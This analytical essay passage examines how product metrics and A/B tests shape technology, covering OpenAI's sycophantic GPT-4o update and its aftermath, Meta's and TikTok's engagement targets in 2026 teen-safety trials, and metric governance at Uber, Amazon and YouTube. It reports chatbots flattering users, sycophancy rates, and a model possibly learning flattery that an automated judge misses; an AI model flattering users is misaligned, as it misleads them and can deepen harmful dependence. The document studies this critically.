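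Selection by A/B test is a weak pressure, though. A decision to accept or reject an update carries at most one bit of information, and a choice among five finalists carries at most log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Even if it had chosen each from five finalists, the tests would have contributed fewer than 12 bits. Training can use millions of ratings, each carrying up to one bit. A/B selection on its own has therefore probably had little influence on chatbot behavior so far, and in the April case the training signal is the more likely cause of the flattery. The A/B test mainly gave managers a reason to overrule the testers.

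The pressure would grow if companies tested many more versions, and each update starts from a version that passed earlier tests. In September 2025, OpenAI bought Statsig, a company that makes tools for product experiments. A direct test would check whether a model encourages people to keep using it in ways that don't help them, for example by recording how often it prolongs a conversation after answering the question or recommends a paid upgrade when a competitor offers the same feature for free.

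### Return visits and growth targets

In early 2023, Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, had OpenAI hire an audience measurement firm to track how many people used the chatbot each hour, day, week and month. Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial, because colleagues were used to judging their work by how impressive it was and didn't see why usage mattered. By April 2025, OpenAI considered the share of people who returned daily or weekly an important measure of an update.

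Schechner and colleagues describe training as shifting away from professionals' judgments of answers and toward one-click feedback from users, an approach staff called "local user preference optimization".

LM Arena, a public leaderboard on which chatbot companies compete, rewards a similar kind of appeal. Visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. On the usual rating scale, a model that wins a share p of its votes against a rival stands 400 × log₁₀(p/(1 − p)) points above it. Raising that share from 50% to 55% adds about 35 points, whether the extra votes come from better answers or more flattering ones. A company that trains on its own users' preferences should also do well on LM Arena, because the voters judge answers in much the same way as those users. Its ranking is therefore not really independent confirmation of the model's quality.

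OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about "whether you leave the product having done what you came for", and that less time in the product often means it worked. OpenAI also said it tracked whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because that shows ChatGPT is useful. Bing counted sessions per user for the same reason. This reasoning makes sense for someone who comes back with a new spreadsheet problem, but it is less convincing for someone who returns every night because the chatbot has replaced their friends.

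In late 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use chatbots more, so the finding doesn't prove that heavy use caused harm. Still, a rise in use is not good evidence that people are thriving.

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, flattered people less and pushed back more against delusions. Some users found it cold. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. A team could reach that target by making ChatGPT faster or more accurate, but also by restoring some of the warmth OpenAI had just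 removed. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Times that the company builds ChatGPT "to help users thrive" and watches return visits as a sign of usefulness.

In December, Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google and asked staff to pause side projects for eight weeks to improve ChatGPT, partly through "better use of user signals". Schechner and colleagues report that Altman believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of training on such feedback and could now benefit from the increase in engagement. Within eight months of the withdrawal, the company was again looking to the same kind of data for growth. It may not have repeated its mistake, since it could give user feedback less weight or combine it with a penalty for flattery. OpenAI still missed its goal of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales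 Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI first tried to retire GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5. Users protested, and within days Altman agreed to keep the old model for paying customers and to track its usage before deciding when to retire it. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) estimates the number at about 100,000 people. Some tried to recreate the model on their own computers. One wrote that other models could say "I love you" but only GPT-4o had made them feel it. Psychologist Stephanie Johnson told Fortune that a friendly chatbot could help isolated people practice social skills, and that some users might grieve its loss as they would a friend's.

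GPT-4o would have scored very well with these users on every measure OpenAI collected from them. They came back daily, preferred its answers and pleaded with the company to keep it. Surveys can show that people regret what they clicked on but won't reveal a dependence they value. To judge whether the attachment was good for them, OpenAI would have needed evidence about the rest of their lives, which its study with MIT had started to collect.

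### What became of OpenAI's promises

In its first statement, OpenAI said it would change its use of feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Three days later, it promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give spot checks more influence, let volunteers try some models early and explain even subtle updates. The most important promise was to treat behavior problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". In July 2025, Georgetown Law observed that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for independent verification.

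The sycophancy test soon appeared in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which reports scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main model, where lower is better. In early A/B tests on real conversations, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. These large drops suggest that a lot of flattery had remained after the rollback.

However, OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training, so the test may have the same weakness as a survey that a company also uses for ranking. If the same kind of automated judge produced both the training and test scores, the model could have learned to keep forms of flattery that the judge misses, even in real conversations. OpenAI could check this by having people who were not involved in the training rate a sample of answers.

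OpenAI has also published tests on related problems. OpenAI reported that an update of October 3, 2025, developed with more than 170 mental health experts, cut unsatisfactory responses to people in distress by 65 to 80%. For later updates, the fixed tests and the results from real users sometimes disagreed:

| Update | Offline result | Online result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | Slightly worse on mental health | Slightly better, with low statistical confidence |
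| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | Acceptable answers on emotional reliance fall from 99.5% to 96.3%, not statistically significant | No increase in undesirable responses |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Acceptable answers on self-harm fall from 96.7% to 90.1%, statistically significant | No increase in undesirable responses |

The GPT-5.1 results come from OpenAI's card for that model, and the others come from its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6* (2026). OpenAI launched all three models.

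The August case is the hardest to reconcile with the promise to block launches. In the self-harm test, where simulated users hold long, deliberately difficult conversations with the model, the share of the model's messages that broke OpenAI's rules tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI shipped the model anyway, citing its online experiments. It had reasons to, since the test exaggerates how often such failures occur in ordinary use and the new model still did better on it than the May version. The online evidence was also better than in April 2025, because OpenAI looked for harmful responses rather than relying on whether people liked the model.

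But dangerous conversations about self-harm are rare, and OpenAI doesn't say how many its online experiments contained, so outsiders can't tell whether the experiments could have detected a tripling. In May, OpenAI said it would investigate the differences between its offline and online results. It made the same commitment in August, after a larger and statistically significant drop.

Neither of the 2026 cards has a section on sycophancy, so they don't show whether the test OpenAI added in 2025 still affects launches. They do suggest that OpenAI has kept its promise to explain smaller updates, including their weaknesses. The company has also introduced checks that can block a model earlier, reporting "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. That process is part of its precautions against a model with dangerous hacking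 abilities, so it isn't evidence that sycophancy would now stop a launch.

A Stanford study described by Vladimir Gubailovsky of the Russian magazine TechInsider is less encouraging. It examined how known weaknesses of language models have changed over the years. Nearly half disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but the tendency to agree with users was one of three that had grown stronger. This finding and OpenAI's figures can both be true, because OpenAI compared GPT-5 with a single predecessor that was known for flattery.

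### What Anthropic and Google disclose

In a passage that Willison quoted in May 2026, Anthropic reported sycophantic behavior in 38% of real conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, the two exceptions among the kinds of personal guidance people ask Claude for. This breakdown is more useful than an average rating because it shows where to look for harm. People who ask about their faith or marriage may also be the least likely to give a thumbs-down to an answer that takes their side.

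These figures describe how Claude behaves but don't show how Anthropic uses feedback. Neither Anthropic nor Google appears to have published an account like OpenAI's of how thumbs ratings or return visits influence training and launches. OpenAI's process is better known mainly because it failed publicly and the company then explained it, so the lack of similar accounts from its rivals is not evidence that their checks are stronger.

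Independent researchers can test finished chatbots without knowing how a company trained them. *SPINE* (2026), for example, measures sycophancy when a user keeps pressing over many turns. A thumbs-up on a single answer would not reveal that the model had given in on the user's tenth attempt.

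## Time-spent targets at Meta and how outsiders learned of them

OpenAI chose what to publish about the update it withdrew, but Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had less choice about disclosing its usage targets because families and state attorneys general sued it and obtained internal documents. In February 2026, a Los Angeles jury heard about a 2015 email in which Mark Zuckerberg set a goal of increasing the time users spent by 12%.

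Zuckerberg told the jury that Meta no longer gives its teams goals for time spent. That may well be true, but documents and testimony from the 2026 trials indicate that Meta kept projecting time spent, comparing it with rivals' figures, and trying to increase the number of visits, a closely related measure.

### From a company goal to a team target

A chief executive can ask for 12% more time, but no single team controls how long people spend in an app. Managers therefore split the goal into quantities that a team can change:

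minutes per day = sessions per day × minutes per session

Suppose people open an app 8 times a day for 5 minutes each, a total of 40 minutes. The team that sends notifications is responsible for the number of sessions, and the team that ranks the feed is responsible for their length. If each team raises its number by 6%, total time rises by about 12% (1.06 × 1.06 ≈ 1.12), even if neither team has a target for total time.

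This also makes the original goal hard to withdraw. If the chief executive drops the 12% goal, the notification team may still have its session target, the ranking formula may still use weights tuned to lengthen visits, and managers may still reject launches that reduce time spent. A promise that teams have no time goals doesn't cover the ranking weights or the launch decisions.

### What Zuckerberg said he had dropped

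In the Los Angeles case, a 20-year-old woman identified in court as Kaley or KGM said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. *Mark Zuckerberg has his day in court* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that when her lawyer, Mark Lanier, raised the 2015 email, Zuckerberg replied that Meta had stopped setting time-spent goals because he didn't think they were the best approach. In a deposition for a separate case in New Mexico, he said the change came around 2017 and that the company had focused on other metrics for most of the past ten years. *'That's not what we're trying to do'* (Lee, 2026) adds that he conceded the early goals had included teenagers' time.

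The date fits Facebook's switch to meaningful social interactions, announced in January 2018. But Facebook still considered time spent in a 2020 launch decision, when it weakened its demotion of "bad for the world" posts until the demotion no longer reduced sessions or time spent.

Lanier also showed jurors later projections, called "milestones", that daily Instagram use would rise from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 minutes by 2026, a 15% increase (Daily Journal, *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial*, 2026). He contrasted documents like these with Zuckerberg's statement to Congress that he did not give the Instagram team "goals around increasing the amount of time" people spend.

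Zuckerberg denied that the milestones were meant to maximize scrolling. He assumes that people will use a product more if it is valuable to them, and he considers this different from telling a team to increase its use.

A company has to forecast usage to plan its servers and advertising sales, and it can do so without wanting usage to rise. Its response to a shortfall shows whether the number was a forecast or a target. If Instagram had reached only 42 minutes in 2025, analysts could have lowered the forecast. If managers had instead asked teams to make up the shortfall, or blocked launches that reduced time spent, the milestone would in effect have been a target. The reported testimony doesn't show which Meta would have done.

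### Time as a proxy for value

Zuckerberg told the jury that his north star was delivering value and a positive experience. Experimenters would call that a goal, not a metric, and he described time spent as a "proxy" for it. Lanier asked whether people might also do more of something because they are addicted. Zuckerberg said that could be true, but he didn't think it applied here.

Time spent can't settle that disagreement, because it would rise in either case. Suppose people spend 40 minutes a day on an app and later regret 4 of them. After a redesign, they spend 46 minutes and regret 10. Total time has risen by 15%, but the time they don't regret is still 36 minutes. A company using time as a proxy for value would at least have to subtract the regretted minutes.

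Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, told the same jury that he doesn't believe people can be clinically addicted to social media, but that there is "problematic use", when someone spends more time on Instagram than they feel good about. A survey can measure that, at least roughly. If Meta reported the results next to the milestones, readers could see whether users welcomed the extra six minutes.

CBS News' *Mark Zuckerberg questioned on Meta's under-13 users and usage goals* reports that Zuckerberg also said Meta tracks time spent to measure its performance against competitors such as TikTok. That is an ordinary business purpose, but a comparison with rivals has no natural stopping point. If TikTok keeps people for ten more minutes, Instagram looks worse without having changed, and the easiest way to look better is to add minutes of its own. Both companies can therefore keep increasing the time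 people spend, even if each only wants to keep up with the other.

### Sessions instead of minutes

Tennessee's attorney general also took Meta to trial, over claims that it concealed harm to teenagers' mental health. In August 2026, Instagram's top data scientist told the jury that the company aims to increase the number of teenagers' sessions, not their total time in the app. According to Law360's *Instagram Wants Teen 'Sessions,' Not Time, Tenn. Jury Told*, the witness admitted that time had been rising too.

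That is what the formula for minutes per day would lead one to expect. If people open an app 8 times a day for 5 minutes and a team raises that to 9.2 times, daily use goes from 40 minutes to 46. The team has met a session target of 15% and, without ever having a time target, produced the same increase as the milestones. Time would stay flat only if each visit became 13% shorter. (The split into sessions is invented. It isn't evidence of how Instagram reached its own figures.)

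Like Bing, Instagram can argue that satisfied people come back. But Bing also wanted fewer queries per session, and Instagram's equivalent might be fewer minutes per visit. People also mostly decide for themselves when to search, whereas an app can prompt a visit by sending a notification. A visit prompted by a notification is weaker evidence of satisfaction than an unprompted one.

Meta's witnesses argued that the company had little reason to exploit teenagers. Zuckerberg said they bring in less than 1% of its advertising revenue, and Mosseri said they rarely click on ads. Law360's *Instagram Algorithm Czar Tells Jury Safety Helps Profits* reports that the executive responsible for Instagram's algorithm told the Tennessee jury that protecting children also protects profits. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, disagreed in testimony at a federal trial in Oakland, California.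 *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reports his view that Meta put profits before safety by focusing on how often and how long people used its products.

The small revenue share is good evidence against the idea that Meta wanted teenagers' minutes in order to sell more ads this quarter, but it doesn't explain why Instagram has a goal for teenagers' sessions. One possible reason is that people who form a habit at 15 may still have it at 25, when they are worth more to advertisers. Another is that the company believes frequent visits show that teenagers find Instagram useful. Either reason could lead to the same goal, so the goal alone doesn't show which one applies.

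### The 90% and the 1.8%

Take a Break is an Instagram feature that reminds people to stop scrolling after a while. Meta's blog post about it said that more than 90% of users who turned it on kept it on. According to internal documents in the Oakland trial, 1.8% of teenagers used it. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Adam Mosseri testified that Instagram's Take a Break feature helped less than hoped* that Mosseri admitted it had "helped, but not nearly as much as we hoped". Mosseri also confirmed that Meta never told parents or the public how few teenagers used it.

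Some reports give 0.18% instead, which may describe a different group or period. Even the higher figure is fewer than one teenager in fifty.

Both of Meta's numbers can be correct because they have different denominators. If 18 of every 1,000 teenagers turn the reminder on and 90% of those keep it, about 16 of the 1,000 still have it. The published 90% describes only the 18, who had looked for a way to cut down and were more likely than most to want to keep the reminder.

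If Instagram turned the reminder on for everyone and half of all teenagers switched it off, the retention rate would drop from 90% to 50%, but the number of teenagers with the reminder would rise from 16 to 500 per 1,000. A team that judged the feature by the figure in the blog post would prefer the earlier version, even though far fewer teenagers used it.

Meta did consider a default. Europa Press' *Meta evitó activar por defecto una protección para adolescentes en Instagram* (2026) reports that the company refused to turn the feature on automatically for teenagers, so as not to harm "key metrics". It isn't hard to see how a default could do that. Say the reminder takes 10 minutes off the day of anyone who has it, and teenagers average 40 minutes:

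| Version | Teenagers with the reminder | Fall in average time |
|---|---|---|
| They have to turn it on | 1.6% | 0.16 minutes (0.4%) |
| On by default, and half switch it off | 50% | 5 minutes (12.5%) |

Teenagers who never asked for a reminder would probably ignore it more often, so the real gap would be smaller. Still, a guardrail that allowed at most a 1% drop in time spent would pass the first version and block the second, because the second reduces time spent by more than that. A company can't sensibly use time spent as a guardrail for a feature meant to reduce it.

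Meta made Take a Break the default for teen accounts in late 2024, about a year after the states sued. The states argued that the company had shipped the effective version, with the feature on by default, only under legal pressure. The timing is consistent with that claim, but Instagram was also moving teenagers to separate accounts with stronger protections, and the new default could have been part of that redesign. The lawsuits may have influenced the redesign too.

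### TikTok's screen-time tool

TikTok judged the success of a similar tool by its newspaper coverage. The evidence comes from a lawsuit Kentucky filed in October 2024. The state had blacked out parts of its complaint, but reporters at Kentucky Public Radio found they could read the hidden text by copying and pasting it. They published the details with NPR.

TikTok's screen-time tool prompts teenagers after a set time on the app, 60 minutes by default. The company found that it reduced their average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to about 107. A project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." According to the complaint, TikTok judged the tool's success by whether it was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage".

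TikTok said that the complaint picked misleading quotations and took outdated documents out of context. One employee's message may not represent the whole company's view, but the drop of a minute and a half, or 1.4%, is harder to dismiss. For a metric whose standard deviation equals its mean, a test with about 84,000 users per group would have an 80% chance of detecting a change that small, so TikTok could measure the tool's effect on time very well. If the complaint is right, TikTok chose to define success differently, so that the tool could succeed by getting good press even if it changed almost nothing.

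### How the cases ended

In March 2026, the Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded Kaley $6 million, most of it from Meta. TikTok and Snapchat had settled with her before the trial. The same month, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law and imposed $375 million in penalties. In August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered the company to pay $567 million, mainly for treatment services for young people, according to NPR's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026).

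The Tennessee and Oakland trials ended without verdicts. The Oakland trial had begun on August 18 with California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey, the first of 29 states that had sued together in 2023. Eight days later, Meta settled with 47 states for up to $17.1 billion. IAPP's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion-dollar settlement* reports that the agreement also halted the Tennessee trial. Texas announced a separate settlement of more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026).

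Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers signed the Oakland judgment on August 26. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that Meta has six months to change its products and ten years to pay. The maximum payment, spread evenly over the ten years, would be about $1.7 billion a year, or 0.85% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

Teenagers will generally have a combined limit of two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram, and they won't be able to use either app between midnight and 6 a.m. unless a parent allows it. Meta also has to block notifications during school hours and offer young users a feed that isn't personalized. These rules will directly limit the heaviest use, and blocking notifications will remove one way of getting teenagers to open the apps. But a teenager who spends 40 minutes a day on Instagram could more than double that without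 reaching two hours, so Meta could comply fully and still try to increase the average time teenagers spend.

None of these outcomes establishes whether the 46-minute milestone was a forecast or a target. The Los Angeles verdict concerned negligence, and the Oakland trial ended in a settlement before Zuckerberg gave the testimony lawyers had expected. The settlement gave the states money and new rules much sooner than appeals would have allowed, but it also deprived the public of several more weeks of testimony about how Instagram makes decisions.

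### What outsiders can demand without a lawsuit

Lawsuits reveal a company's metrics slowly and selectively. The states began investigating Meta in 2021, sued in 2023 and reached a courtroom in 2026. The lawyers on each side choose which documents to show, and Zuckerberg complained more than a dozen times that Lanier was mischaracterizing what he had written.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to state in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommender systems and why some count for more than others. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the systemic risks of their services every year, including risks to minors and to mental well-being, and take effective steps to reduce them. They must undergo independent audits and publish reports, from which they may remove confidential information. Regulators can ask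 how these platforms designed and tested their algorithms, and approved researchers can apply for data.

In February 2026, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's design broke the Act, partly because TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. The Commission could similarly ask Meta how many teenagers use Take a Break.

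US states have taken a different approach, with less success. A 2022 California law required platforms to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech, though the reports would not have covered time spent. A federal appeals court found in 2024 that this requirement probably violated the First Amendment, and California later agreed not to enforce it. Minnesota's Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act, passed in 2024, comes closer to covering time spent because it requires platforms to explain how they assess the quality of content and to describe their larger product experiments.

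The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research center at Georgetown University, proposed broader rules in *Better Feeds* (2025). Platforms would publish the data and weights behind their feeds, along with the metrics they use to judge long-term value to users. They would also run long holdouts and publish the aggregate results.

| Rule or proposal | What it might have revealed at Meta | What it would probably have missed |
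|---|---|---|
| EU rules on ranking parameters | Whether predicted time counts in the ranking of posts | Team targets and milestones |
| EU risk assessments and requests for data | Use of Take a Break, and any estimate of what a default would do | For the public, whatever Meta removed as confidential |
| Minnesota's law | A test of the default, if Meta ran one | Forecasts, and decisions made without an experiment |
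| Knight-Georgetown proposals | The preference for sessions, and how teenagers fared after a year with the reminder | Harms that nobody included in the holdout's measurements |

The difference between the first two rows matters most here, because a list of ranking parameters describes the model objective, while the court disputes were about a team target and a launch decision. Someone could know every weight in Instagram's feed ranking and still not know that the company had declined to turn on a safety feature because of its metrics.

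### The case against disclosure

Companies object that people will game anything they publish. That is a reason to keep ranking weights secret, but not session targets or the adoption rate of Take a Break. Publishers adapted to Facebook's 2018 formula, and they could have done so faster if they had known that a long comment was worth 30 likes. But nobody can use a session target or an adoption rate to get a post in front of more people.

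The need to protect trade secrets partly justifies keeping metrics private. Bing doesn't publish its measures of search success, and it would presumably have invested less in them if Google could copy them. A rival could also learn something from Instagram's milestones about where the company expected to grow. Publishing such information a year or two late would remove much of its value to rivals, and the public would still learn of it far sooner than it did with the 2015 email, which took eleven years to reach a jury.

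The most serious objection to disclosure is that it discourages companies from studying harm, because an internal study that finds it can become a court exhibit. There were signs of this in Oakland, where lawyers questioned Mosseri about whether staff had limited the teen safety data he saw. Mosseri said he hadn't known of any such limit, according to Bell (2026), in *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'*. If staff did limit the data, fear of disclosure may have kept a warning from the person best placed to act on it.

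A rule that only makes companies publish what they already know would give them more reason not to measure. Requiring the measurement as well, as the Knight-Georgetown holdouts would, removes that incentive. But a company that must publish five measures of teenagers' well-being will work on those five and may neglect a sixth. Letting the company choose what to publish is hardly safer. Meta chose the 90% figure when it voluntarily published a number about Take a Break.

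The Oakland settlement sets up a more private arrangement, in which an independent auditor will assess Meta's compliance for five years. The auditor will have the right to talk to the attorneys general and what OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026) quotes as "expansive access to information and resources". An auditor can read a launch review without showing it to publishers or competitors. To catch another case like Take a Break, the auditor would have to ask why Meta rejected a safety feature, as well as check that the required ones are switched on.

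Meta will also share data with a new research foundation, but only from users who consent. Teenagers who consent may differ from those who use the apps most, so the foundation will need to check who is missing from the data before it draws conclusions about teenagers in general.

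## Metric owners, review boards and retirement

The auditor in the Oakland settlement comes from outside Meta and will serve for five years. In most companies, only employees maintain the metrics between launches. They have to keep the definitions consistent, notice when a metric no longer serves its purpose, and replace it while other people's work still depends on it.

### One name, several numbers

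Uber counts "shopping sessions" to track how much riders use its app. For the same city and period, one internal tool showed 6.53 million sessions and another showed 6.20 million, because the second used an outdated filter that missed some of the states a rider can be in during a session. The gap was about 5%, and few product changes move a metric that much, so two teams could look at the same week and disagree about whether the business had grown.

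In a set of slides, Airbnb (2022) recalls similar trouble: different teams reported different numbers, a correction to one table didn't reach the tables other teams had built from it, and decision makers lost trust in the data.

Airbnb and LinkedIn each built a metric registry, a central list of definitions from which software calculates each metric wherever people use it. dbt Labs' *Ep 1* reports that Airbnb's registry, Minerva, grew to more than 12,000 metrics and 4,000 dimensions, which are ways of splitting a metric, such as by country. Chircus's *Democratizing Metric Definition and Discovery at Airbnb* describes a framework that calculates metrics daily and sends them to reports, experiments and anomaly-detection software. LinkedIn's registry is the Unified Metrics Platform. Surlaker and Xu explain that a metric's users write its logic, and the platform keeps the definition the same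 everywhere.

A registry helps a company detect proxy divergence, because a disagreement between a holdout and an A/B test is informative only if the company counts sessions the same way in both. But a consistently calculated metric can still be invalid. Facebook could have calculated its "meaningful social interactions" metric the same way in every dashboard and still rewarded arguments.

### What Uber's committees decide

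Uber's registry is called uMetric. Yu, Wu and Wang (2021) report in *The Journey Towards Metric Standardization* that its developers worked with more than 30 teams and 10,000 metrics, and found that a popular metric could have 10 or even 100 near-copies. uMetric treats near-copies such as "completed trips in New York" and "completed trips in San Francisco" as one metric, and the user supplies the city.

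Anyone can propose a metric by writing its formula and describing its main uses. Software rewrites the formula in a standard form and compares it with the formulas of existing metrics. If someone proposes a trip completion ratio, for example, the software suggests dividing the existing metric for completed trips by the one for total trips.

Uber set up verification committees to settle metric disputes that software can't. For example, the ride-sharing teams want to split completed trips by type of ride, while the food delivery teams want to split them by type of food. The committees, made up of people who know each product line well, decide how much a single metric should cover and which data source is reliable enough for it. If no source is good enough, they decide who has to fix one.

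The committees' work is slow, so Uber sorts metrics into tiers. This lets the committees concentrate on the most important metrics and lets teams try new ones locally without a review. However, a team can spend months optimizing a local metric before anyone outside the team looks at it.

Uber also tests the data behind each metric. Each source must be recent enough, complete and free of duplicate rows, and its copies in different data centers must match within a set margin. A metric meets the standard only if all its sources pass. When a source fails, its owner has to respond.

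These tests show whether Uber calculates a metric correctly, but not whether raising it still helps anyone. One of Uber's well-known metrics is the driver acceptance rate, the number of requests that drivers accept divided by the number offered to them. Uber reasons that a higher rate shortens waiting times, which makes riders more likely to choose Uber again.

Suppose drivers accept 80 of 100 offers, and 10 of the 20 they refuse are for trips to a distant suburb. If Uber stopped offering those trips, the acceptance rate would rise from 80% to 89%, but ten people would have no chance of getting a ride. The data would still be recent, complete and free of duplicates. An expert on a verification committee might well object, but the questions Yu and colleagues list for the committees concern scope, data sources and ownership. Bing's checklist for new offline metrics also covers whether the company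 should measure something at all.

### Amazon's Wednesday meeting

At their weekly business review, Amazon's executives discuss whether a metric is the right one. The fullest description is Commoncog's *The Amazon Weekly Business Review (WBR)*, a sympathetic account of how the meeting should work. Its author learned the method from Colin Bryar, a former Amazon executive, and helped Bryar explain it to clients.

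Every Wednesday morning, the executives go through 400 to 500 metrics in an hour, or about eight seconds for each. They discuss only the exceptions. If a metric has moved no more than usual, its owner says "nothing to see here" and everyone glances at the graph before moving on. If it has moved unusually or missed its target for several weeks, the owner has to explain why or admit to not knowing. The finance department runs the meeting and can audit any metric, which provides a check from outside the team whose work is being measured.

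Amazon distinguishes between output metrics, such as sales and profit, and *controllable input metrics*, such as the number of products in stock, which a team can change directly. Most of the goals that top executives track are input metrics. Executives ask three questions about a metric in the meeting:

1. Is it worth discussing? If it is an output metric, they should be looking for the inputs that drive it.
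2. If it is an input metric, is it the right one?
3. How does Amazon measure it?

Uber's list doesn't include the second question. Amazon is supposed to drop an input metric if teams keep raising it but doing so no longer affects the output.

Reviewers who concentrate on exceptions can miss a slow decline. A metric that falls by 0.2% a week may look normal every Wednesday, but it will be down about 10% after a year. Amazon's standard graph makes such a decline easier to see because it shows the past six weeks next to the past twelve months, with the previous year's figures behind them.

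Amazon also reads customers' stories aloud at some of the meetings. The customer service department chooses them and doesn't have to pick the most common complaint. In one case, a software error had placed repeated $1 holds on the credit cards of a few customers, too few to change an average much. One customer wrote that her card was declined when she tried to buy medicine for her child. Amazon investigated and found that the same error had caused problems elsewhere that the company had not noticed.

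### Four versions of the selection metric

When Amazon expanded from books into other products, it wanted to offer a better selection. In *Working Backwards*, Bryar and Bill Carr, another former Amazon executive, describe how the company measured this. Commoncog's *Amazon’s Category Expansion* quotes their account at length, along with an interview in which Bryar adds some details. The metric went through four versions:

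| Version | How a team could raise it without helping customers |
|---|---|
| Number of product pages | Add products that nobody wants |
| Number of times customers viewed those pages | Attract people to products that are out of stock |
| Percentage of views in which the product was in stock | Keep products in stock that can't ship quickly |
| Percentage of views in which the product was in stock and ready for two-day shipping | Remove pages for products that are hard to keep in stock |

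The last row is an inference from the formula, and Bryar and Carr don't report that anyone did this.

Teams responded to the first version immediately by adding thousands of products, often through distributors, who charged more than manufacturers. At the weekly review, executives could see that the number of pages was rising while sales were not. The cost of holding inventory rose because the warehouses were filling up with goods that few people wanted. Bryar didn't blame the managers, who he said had done what they were asked to do.

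Bryar and Carr give less evidence about the second and third versions. They say that executives kept asking at the meetings whether improving the metric would produce the result they wanted. They explain the changes by saying that a team should get no credit for a page that customers don't view or for a product it can't keep in stock. They don't say whether teams had already exploited these gaps or executives foresaw the problem.

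The final version counts views instead of sales because a sales-based metric would leave out a popular product that a team had let run out of stock. Suppose customers view two products 1,000 times each. One is in stock and sells 50 units, and the other is out of stock and sells none. If Amazon weighted the products by sales, it would calculate that 100% of demand was in stock, because the second product had no sales to count. Weighting them by views gives 50%.

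Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, worried that the final version of the metric was too narrow. Another executive, Jeff Wilke, argued that it would lead to improvements across the whole retail business, and they agreed to try it for a while. The metric could be too narrow because a team could raise its score by offering fewer products. For example, if customers view a category's pages 1,000 times and the product is ready to ship in 800 cases, the score is 80%. Deleting the pages behind the other 200 views would raise the score to 100%. Tracking how many of the products customers want are offered, alongside the percentage, would expose this.

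The process took a little over a year. Bryar says sales rose when teams improved the final metric, but this is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, because much else at Amazon changed during that time.

Counting products can also be reasonable. Bryar and Carr's examples of executive goals include adding 500 products to the musical instruments category in France. Customers may gain a lot from a larger catalog when a category has few products.

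The meeting worked in this case because the faulty metric failed to raise sales. It would be a poor check on a metric that raised sales at customers' expense, such as a count of Prime sign-ups that includes unwanted ones.

### How YouTube gave up views

Amazon replaced its metric because it did not track the goal. A company may also retire a metric because people have learned to game it, scores have nearly reached their maximum, or outsiders object to it, as they did to Meta's goals for time spent. YouTube's first replacement began inside the company, after engineers studied what viewers were doing.

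In 2011, YouTube launched a machine-learning system that recommended videos to maximize views. Views rose sharply, and the team was pleased. But when it examined individual visits, it found that some visits with the most views seemed to be the worst for the viewer. Goodrow told Businessworld reporter Tandon that one viewer had clicked on four videos before finding the boxing match they wanted. Each wrong video counted as a view, so the system had learned to recommend more of them ahead of the right one. A chart of total views would not have revealed this problem because it would have shown only the increase.

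In September 2011, Goodrow emailed YouTube's leaders to propose a new target. John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters* tells the story, and *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences* quotes the email's opening: "All other things being equal, our goal is to increase [video] watch time". YouTube made the switch in March 2012, and views fell by almost 20% in a day. Goodrow later told Business Insider that the drop had alarmed everybody.

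With 20% fewer views, the average view had to last 25% longer to keep total watch time the same (1/0.8 = 1.25). Total watch time increased immediately, and many videos with misleading titles and thumbnails began to disappear. This was strong evidence that the old system had wasted viewers' clicks, but weaker evidence that viewers were better off, because YouTube was judging the change by the metric it had just adopted. In its 2012 announcement, YouTube took longer viewing as a sign that people were happier with what they found, and mentioned that it also created more opportunities for revenue.

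Video creators also had to adapt. Some had shortened their videos so that more viewers would reach the end, while others had lengthened them to collect more minutes. YouTube told them that neither tactic would necessarily work, because it was now trying to lengthen the whole viewing session. It announced this after changing the recommendations, and promised detailed watch-time statistics within a few weeks.

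### From watch time to satisfaction

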